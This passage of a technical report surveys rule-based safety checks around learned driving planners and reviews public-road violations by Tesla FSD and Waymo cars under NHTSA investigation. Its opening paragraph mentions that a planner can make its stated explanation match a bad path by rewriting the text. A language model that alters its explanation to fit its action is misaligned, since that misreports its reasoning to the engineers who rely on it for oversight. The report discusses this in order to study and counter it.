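A planner can also make its text and path agree by changing the wrong one. If the text says to stop at the red light but the path continues, changing the path to stop would make them agree, but so would changing the text to say that the car should continue. Nvidia's reward for good explanations discourages changing the text this way by comparing it with a reference explanation. In its last training stage, however, Senna-2 adjusts the language model's decision to match the path, which is safe only if reinforcement learning has already made the path a good one.

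## Adding rule checks around a learned planner

A program can test whether a planned path crosses the stop line at a red light, even if nobody can explain why the planner chose that path. Developers can use this test to add a penalty to the training loss for every plan that crosses the line, or they can have the planner propose several plans and discard any that cross it. They can also run a separate program while the car is driving that checks the final plan and brakes if necessary.

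Adding a penalty to the training loss makes violations rarer, but it doesn't check the plans the model produces while driving. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) gives the example of VAD, whose planning constraints apply only during training. Generating several candidate plans and choosing among them adds a check, but it can't help when all the candidates are bad.

### How DriveSafer repairs a plan

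DriveSafer combines training penalties with a choice among candidates. Sural and Rajkumar started from DiffusionDrive and changed it in four steps:

1. They added three penalties to the training loss. One is the share of planned positions that lie outside the drivable area on a map, and another applies to jerk above a limit. The third grows as the car comes closer than a set distance to another road user. If that distance were 3 metres, passing a cyclist at 2 metres would add 1 to the sum and passing at 4 metres would add nothing.
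2. They added a small network layer that predicts where other road users will go. Training can use their recorded positions, but these aren't available while driving, and DiffusionDrive only locates other road users at the present moment.
3. They made variations of the planner's favourite plan by changing its heading or speed by 5% or shifting it sideways by less than a metre. The planner's second and third choices also became candidates.
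4. A program scores every candidate for safety, using the predicted positions and the map, and the planner outputs the safest one.

With DriveSafer, zero-score scenes on navtest fell from 653 to 340, and scenes in which the car left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154. If the other zero-score scenes are collisions, as the PDMS formula implies, collisions fell only from 205 to 186. The published collision score also rose by just 0.1 points. DriveSafer is therefore much better at keeping the car on the road but hardly better at avoiding other traffic.

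The map probably explains much of this difference. DriveSafer uses a map while driving, and PDMS uses one to judge whether the car left the road. DriveSafer can therefore check its plans against much the same information used to score them, while DiffusionDrive has to find the road edge with cameras and lidar. DriveSafer also assumes that the car's estimated position is accurate to within a fraction of a lane, and an outdated map at a work zone could make it reject the correct path. Sural and Rajkumar don't report how much the training penalties contributed on their own.

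A planner can also filter its candidates without a map. *DiffVLA++* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a separate network to find the drivable area in the front-camera image and discarded candidates that fell outside it. It then ranked the rest by a weighted sum of predicted rule scores. Driving direction had a weight of 6 and collisions a weight of 4. The system also predicted a traffic-light score for every candidate but left it out of the sum, so the ranking did not account for traffic-light violations.

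### Textbook planners on UniAD's perception

When a car hits a parked vehicle, its perception may have missed the vehicle, or its planner may have ignored a correct detection. *Look* tried to separate these causes by replacing only UniAD's learned planner and leaving its perception unchanged.

The replacements were sixteen textbook planners, made by combining four ways of finding a path with four ways of choosing the car's motion along it. They used the objects, predicted movements and road area from UniAD's network, with no detailed map. Look ran them in HUGSIM, with extra cars inserted into many of the scenes.

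UniAD's own planner had a driving score of 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher, and the best reached 41.8. That planner finds a path with hybrid A*, a search over positions and headings that a car can physically follow, and then optimises the acceleration and steering. Picking the best of sixteen slightly inflates its lead, but the lead is about seven standard errors, and Look hadn't tuned any of the planners on HUGSIM.

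| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| Steering at the test car | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 of the 436 scenarios. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route, so the perception was good enough for a safe drive, and Look attributes these collisions to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the runs can't show which part failed.

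Planning errors therefore explain at least about one crash in six. The true share could be much higher, because a textbook planner can also plan badly from good perception. The 31 cases also leave some doubt, since the two planners drive different paths, so the perception network receives different images. Running both planners with the true positions of the other cars would settle more cases, but Look didn't do this.

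The textbook planner's lead was largest (14.6 points) in scenarios where the two planners drove at similar speeds, so caution doesn't explain the improvement, even though the textbook planner sets off more slowly. It did no better against cars that steered at it, because UniAD didn't predict the turn. It also left the route more often at junctions, where the predicted road area often omitted the road it needed. Newer learned planners can do better still. WA-JEPA, for example, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

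### Refining plans that stall, collide or brake abruptly

An optimiser can also repair a learned plan instead of replacing the planner. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CLRE, mostly using VAD.

CLRE takes VAD's plan for the next three seconds and searches for a better one. The search rewards progress along the route, which counters stalling. It penalises straying from VAD's path and getting close to the road edge or to other road users' predicted positions. Because a single search can settle on a poor plan, CLRE runs the search from eight different starting manoeuvres, including braking and moving to one side. It then discards any plan that would bring the car within 5 centimetres of another road user's predicted outline, and follows the best remaining one.

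To avoid abrupt braking, CLRE applies the brake in proportion to how far the car exceeds its target speed. It also uses a forward radar to limit the speed so that the car can stop before reaching an obstacle, whatever VAD predicts.

On Bench2Drive's 220 routes, CLRE raised VAD's driving score from 42.3 to 55.9. Collisions fell from 117 to 97 even though the car covered more distance. On one route, VAD without CLRE produced a zero-length plan and the car stayed at the start until time ran out, but with CLRE it completed the route. The overall success rate rose only from 20.9% to 28.6%, so most routes still failed.

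Hu and colleagues removed one part at a time on 36 of the routes:

| Version | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLRE | 63.6 | 75.2 | 10 |
| Without the reward for progress | 53.1 | 57.6 | 2 |
| Without the check against predicted outlines | 58.3 | 74.4 | 17 |
| Without the radar limit and gradual braking | 61.6 | 75.6 | 16 |

The version without the reward for progress had the fewest collisions, but it also drove more slowly and completed less of each route, so it may have avoided some collisions only because it stalled before reaching other traffic. Removing either of the other two parts raised collisions with almost no change in distance, which is better evidence that those parts prevent crashes.

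If every candidate fails the check, CLRE follows the centre of the route at the car's current speed and relies on the radar to slow it. This keeps the car moving, but the backup path doesn't have to pass the check that the candidates failed. CLRE is also currently too slow for a real car. Together, CLRE and VAD take about 230 milliseconds per step. The simulator needs a command every 50 milliseconds, so it waits for them to finish.

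### Turning a traffic rule into a number

A program can check only rules that someone has written as a calculation. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, did this for five rules, covering obstacles, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. For a red light, they calculate the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

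safe speed = √(2 × braking deceleration × distance to the stop line)

A car that decelerates at 4 m/s² can stop within 18 metres from a speed of up to 12 m/s. If the car is going faster than that with 18 metres left, the guard that checks the learned planner's commands applies the brakes. When a command breaks any of the guard's five limits, the guard replaces it with the command closest to the planner's that satisfies them all, and engineers can trace each change to the rule that caused it.

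Many legal rules are harder to express because they depend on the order of events and apply separately to every other road user. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) describes how researchers write these rules in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", so that they can measure by how much a path keeps or breaks each rule. For a speed limit, the measure could be the lowest value of the limit minus the car's speed along the path, so −2 m/s would mean that the car exceeded the limit by up to 2 m/s.

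The right limits also depend on road conditions. A car travelling at 12 m/s needs 18 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², but 36 metres if ice halves that deceleration. Limits fixed in advance are therefore either unsafe on bad roads or too cautious on good ones. *VLM-CASE* (2026) proposes using a vision-language model to adjust them, but *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) avoids such models in its safety layer because they may respond slowly and hallucinate.

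### Errors that the planner and the check share

A check that uses the planner's own detections can't brake for a pedestrian the planner missed. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that separating the check from the planner matters when the planner and its model of the world share an error.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues made the obstacle check independent of the planner's network by using radar, which detects solid objects of any kind. In one scene, the planner drove towards a painted wall that it had mistaken for open road, and the guard intervened. But radar can't detect the color of a traffic light, so the red-light rule still depends on the planner's network.

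*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system with an independent detector, cross-checks between camera and lidar, and a vision-language model that checks for missed or falsely detected objects. The system nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals on Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of rare hazards. Better detection may explain part of this reduction, since the researchers trained extra detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles.

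Independent sensors don't help with every mistake. *Causal Scene Narration* points out that checks on distance and speed can't detect that a vision-language planner has misread a direction. A car that turns left instead of right may still keep a safe distance from everyone. Smirnova and colleagues warn that filtering finished plans can fail in unfamiliar conditions, where violations are harder to detect. Fine-tuning on compliant examples, as they did for traffic signs, needs no filter, but nothing stops the planner if it still breaks a rule.

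### Braking too often

A check that brakes at every doubtful moment prevents crashes but makes the car hard to use. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in an early system that Toyota's self-driving division tested on public roads. The system checked each learned plan for collisions, red lights, stop signs and right of way, and replaced a bad plan with the most similar safe one. In simulation, collisions fell from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, while cases of driving too passively rose from 214 to 277. During more than 150 miles in San Francisco, with safety drivers on board, replacement plans controlled the car about 7.9% of the time.

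The five-rule guard has a similar drawback. Fail2Drive tests each hazard in a familiar and an unfamiliar form. On the unfamiliar ones, the guard raised the success rate of TFv6, a recent camera, lidar and radar planner, from 70.7% to 81.3%. On the familiar ones, where there were fewer crashes to prevent, success fell from 93.3% to 92.3%. The share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%. The figures for TFv6 without the guard come from a public leaderboard, so some of these changes may be due to differences between the test set-ups.

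Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reply that a benchmark shouldn't treat a cautious stop as a milder form of crash. Their argument is reasonable when the car stops in front of an obstacle, but less so when it stops in moving traffic, where someone may drive into it.

*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger drop in performance. When the planner seemed uncertain, a fallback replaced its plan with the closest of 20 fixed paths. Progress on navtest fell from 86.5 to between 8 and 13, and PDMS fell from 90.3 to about 65. This is weak evidence against rule checks, because uncertainty triggered the fallback, not a broken rule. The best warning signal caught 62.8% of the plans that scored zero, but it was right less often overall (73.6%) than a system that never warned (84.4%). Sima and colleagues instead adjust the network during use to reduce its uncertainty, which raised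 PDMS to 92.6 in open-loop tests.

Another approach is to give the car alternatives to stopping when every plan fails the rule checks. *AutoAgent0* uses a vision-language model to choose a manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, driving round the obstacle or reversing. A program draws the path, which is then checked against the same rules. In some cases where *AutoAgent0* avoided a crash, the car still stopped because no available manoeuvre passed.

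A second planner can also prevent needless stops. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines the rule-based PDM-Closed with FlowDrive*, a learned planner that already includes some hand-written selection. A shared check rejects any plan predicted to cause a collision within two seconds, and the car makes an emergency stop only if both plans fail. Across 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, at least one plan failed in 0.70% of time steps, but both failed in only 0.12%.

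Adding the check cut at-fault collisions from 40 to 16. Le Large and colleagues judged that no planner could have avoided ten of those 16, for example because the scenario began with a crash already under way. But a camera-based version would not have nuPlan's map and object positions, so it would probably miss more hazards or brake more often.

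## Traffic violations by learned driving systems on public roads

Evidence of traffic violations on public roads comes from owners' complaints, crash reports, videos and official investigations, because nobody scores every plan a car makes there. These sources leave little doubt that cars with learned planners sometimes run red lights and enter oncoming lanes, but they don't show how often or why.

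### The investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving

In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible for obeying the law.

The investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), its opening document, lists 58 reports, which include 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most of the reports allege one of three kinds of violation:

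| Alleged violation | Owners' complaints | Manufacturer's crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light or misreading its state | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an oncoming lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some reports appear in more than one row. In each of the six red-light crashes, the Tesla entered the junction on red and collided with another vehicle. Four of these crashes injured someone.

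In at least some of the crashes, the car stopped completely before driving into the junction. This is especially dangerous because a driver who has watched the car stop at a red light has little reason to expect it to start moving again. NHTSA is therefore examining whether drivers had enough warning and time to react.

Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem might be repeatable. The system may have had trouble with the junction's layout, the position of its lights or its map data. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the issue there, but a fix for one junction may not help at similar ones.

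Within eight weeks, the count had grown to 80. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla on 3 December, refers to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. It also lists violations at railway crossings as part of the alleged defect. News of the investigation may have prompted some of the new complaints, so the increase doesn't show that violations had become more common.

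In early September 2026, NHTSA's investigation was still at its first stage, a preliminary evaluation, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). The count was still about 80, and NHTSA had not ordered a recall. The agency can close the case, move it to a more detailed engineering analysis or seek a recall.

A driver alleged that a Tesla running Full Self-Driving (FSD) version 14.3.7 failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*).

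NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2024 into how FSD performs in poor visibility. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that it covers nine incidents, one of them fatal. NHTSA upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026, and some news coverage makes the two investigations easy to confuse.

### Tesla's response

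Tesla didn't immediately respond to a request for comment when the investigation into traffic violations opened, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025). In its published requests to NHTSA for more time, Tesla discusses its workload but not whether FSD broke traffic laws.

In January 2026, Tesla told NHTSA that answering three large information requests in short succession was "unduly burdensome". According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. Tesla said the keyword search that produced these records had returned many items unrelated to traffic violations, so 8,313 is not a count of violations. Once it had found the relevant incidents, Tesla expected to process 10 a week.

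NHTSA moved the deadline for ten of its eleven questions to 23 February. It later gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and software changes. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (March 2026) records an agreement to limit those answers to FSD (Supervised) and leave out the older FSD (Beta).

Sina reports that in lawsuits over crashes, Tesla has generally blamed drivers for failing to supervise the car. That argument may settle who is legally responsible, but it doesn't explain why the system planned to run a red light.

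### Which versions are end-to-end?

Tesla's release notes for FSD version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, described a single end-to-end neural network that replaced the hand-written code for driving on city streets. Violations at city junctions by version 12 or later are therefore relevant to learned planners, but hand-written code may have caused those by earlier versions.

The investigation covers every software version. NHTSA asked Tesla which version was involved in each incident, but its opening document and letter don't list any. The 80 reports therefore can't be divided into failures of the end-to-end network and failures of the older code, although any that involve recent software on city streets are failures of the network.

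### Robotaxis in school zones

Tesla also runs a small robotaxi service with software meant to drive without human supervision. In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that these cars exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists about 1,000 affected cars, all 2026 Model Ys and Cybercabs, and no crashes or injuries.

The evidence is limited. NHTSA counts four incidents, three of which come from social media videos linked in the petition. The fourth is listed as a complaint and is probably the petition itself, so there may be only three separate events.

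To establish that a car was speeding, a video would need to show the car's speed, the posted limit, and that the limit applied at the time. Many school-zone limits apply only at certain hours or while a light is flashing, so a planner can read the number on the sign correctly and still choose the wrong speed.

NHTSA is reviewing the petition and hasn't confirmed the allegation. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the request for a full investigation, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (Claims Journal, 2026).

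Even the size of the fleet is uncertain. Lambert notes that in June 2026, volunteers tracking the service counted only a few dozen active cars in three Texas cities. NHTSA's figure may include cars that Tesla had registered but wasn't yet using. Three incidents would be a much higher rate among 30 active cars than among 1,000, though the distance driven through active school zones would be a better measure of exposure than the number of cars.

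### The fatal stop-sign crash in New Jersey

On 6 July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left. The Civic's 82-year-old driver died. The Tesla's driver and three passengers went to the hospital with moderate injuries.

That is the state police's account, and local news reports didn't mention any driver-assistance system. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA. Tesla had marked the system as "Verified Engaged", which means the company's own data confirmed it was active.

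It isn't clear which system was active. Lambert's headline uses "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot", but Autopilot is Tesla's more basic system, which mainly keeps the car in its lane and at a set speed. If Autopilot was active, it may not have been set up to obey the sign, and the crash would not be evidence about end-to-end planning.

Sina describes a Florida case in which a car with Autopilot engaged ran a stop sign, killing one person and seriously injuring another. In August 2025, a jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over the crash.

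"Engaged" can also mean that the system was active for only part of the 30 seconds before impact, because manufacturers have to report a crash if it was active at any point in that time. At 50 km/h, a car travels more than 400 metres in 30 seconds, so the driver may have taken over well before the junction. Tesla redacted three fields in the public version of its New Jersey report, and the police investigation was still open in September 2026.

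In another crash, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system. Without that finding, the crash might have looked like a planning failure. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* calls the system Autopilot, while Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, calls it Full Self-Driving.

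### Waymo and school buses

In late 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, over incidents in which its cars failed to slow fully or stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal. The NTSB began a similar investigation several months later.

A stopped school bus is harder for a planner to handle than a stop sign. Drivers must stop while the bus is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, often even if they are approaching from the opposite direction. The planner has to notice a signal on a vehicle that may be partly hidden, work out whether the rule applies on that kind of road, and wait until the signal ends.

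Waymo's planner is also learned. In December 2025, Waymo described its software as a large learned model that also produces explicit information about road users and the road, with a separate layer that checks planned paths. The company doesn't describe the planner as a single network from camera to path, and its cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras.

The school-bus incidents are therefore evidence that planners that aren't purely end-to-end also break traffic rules. They are weaker evidence about whether path checks work, because a check can't stop a car for a school bus if nobody wrote that rule into it or if the perception system missed the stop arm.

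The driver's role is simpler in these cases because a Waymo robotaxi has nobody at the wheel to cause or prevent a violation, although remote staff can still advise the car.

### Did the car misread the light or ignore it?

When cars stopped at a red light and then drove on, investigators saw this as a sign of a bad decision rather than a failure to detect the light, according to Sina. This is plausible, but NHTSA doesn't draw that conclusion in its opening document, and some complainants say the car misread the light or displayed it wrongly.

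Stopping first doesn't prove the car read its own light correctly. It might have stopped behind another car and followed when that car moved. It might also have read the light correctly at first and then reacted to a green light for the next lane.

The data that NHTSA requested from Tesla could separate some of these explanations. For every crash, NHTSA wants a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. It should include how the system classified the light, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, what the system planned to do, and any steering, braking or acceleration by the driver. For a car that ran a red light, the entries could be read roughly like this:

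| System's reading of the light | Planned response | Driver's input | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, or no light | Continue | None | Perception |
| Red, but assigned to another lane | Continue | None | Linking the light to the lane |
| Red, for the car's own lane | Continue | None | Planning |
| Red, for the car's own lane | Stop | Accelerator pressed | None in the planner |

The third row needs some caution with an end-to-end network, because the part that plans the path may not use the reading shown in the log, as the tests of RedLight-VLA suggested. Engineers could replay the recorded images through the same software version and change one thing at a time, such as the colour of the light in the next lane. If the car stayed put only after that change, the neighbouring light would be the likely cause.

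Even a complete timeline wouldn't be enough to determine why the network had learned the wrong response, because a shortcut in the training data and a lack of similar junctions could both produce the same log entry.

### Comparing the cars with human drivers

The number of reports can't be used to calculate a violation rate, because most violations harm nobody and enter NHTSA's files only if someone complains. The 44 complaints at the start of the investigation included only three crashes. Crash reports are more systematic because manufacturers must file them, but they can arrive late. By October 2025, NHTSA had opened an audit after finding numerous Tesla reports about crashes that had happened "several months or more" earlier (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Redactions are a further problem, which Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise again in connection with three more deaths in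 *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

Tesla publishes a crash rate for FSD, which Sina cites as one major crash per 5.3 million miles. Tesla says this is better than the human average, but critics reply that people use driver assistance mostly on easy roads such as motorways.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that FSD and human drivers are equally safe, with one crash per million miles in cities and one per four million on motorways. If FSD does 80% of its driving on motorways, it has 4 crashes in 10 million miles. If human drivers do 50% of their driving on motorways, they have 6.25 crashes over the same distance. FSD would have 36% fewer crashes without being safer on either kind of road.

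For traffic lights, a better measure would be violations per red light encountered, on similar roads and at similar times. Tesla could count these in the same cars with FSD on and off, using the same cameras and definition of a violation. NHTSA has asked for miles driven in each state, which would help, but mileage doesn't show how many red lights the cars encountered. Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, so the comparison would have to account for difficult junctions where they prefer to drive themselves.

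It would also need to include the violations that drivers prevented. If FSD started to run 100 red lights and drivers braked in time at 95 of them, only 5 violations would occur. Those 5 help show how safe a supervised car is today, but judging the planner, or predicting how the car would drive unsupervised, requires counting all 100.

Comparisons with benchmarks should also use the larger number, because nobody brakes for the planner in a simulator. RedLight-VLA's rate of about one red light in 15 comes from an open-loop test. Closed-loop tests are closer to real driving but usually too small to measure rare violations. If a planner ran one red light in 10,000, a fleet using it that met a million red lights a day would run about 100 of them, but a test with 1,000 red lights would have about a 90% chance of finding no violations.
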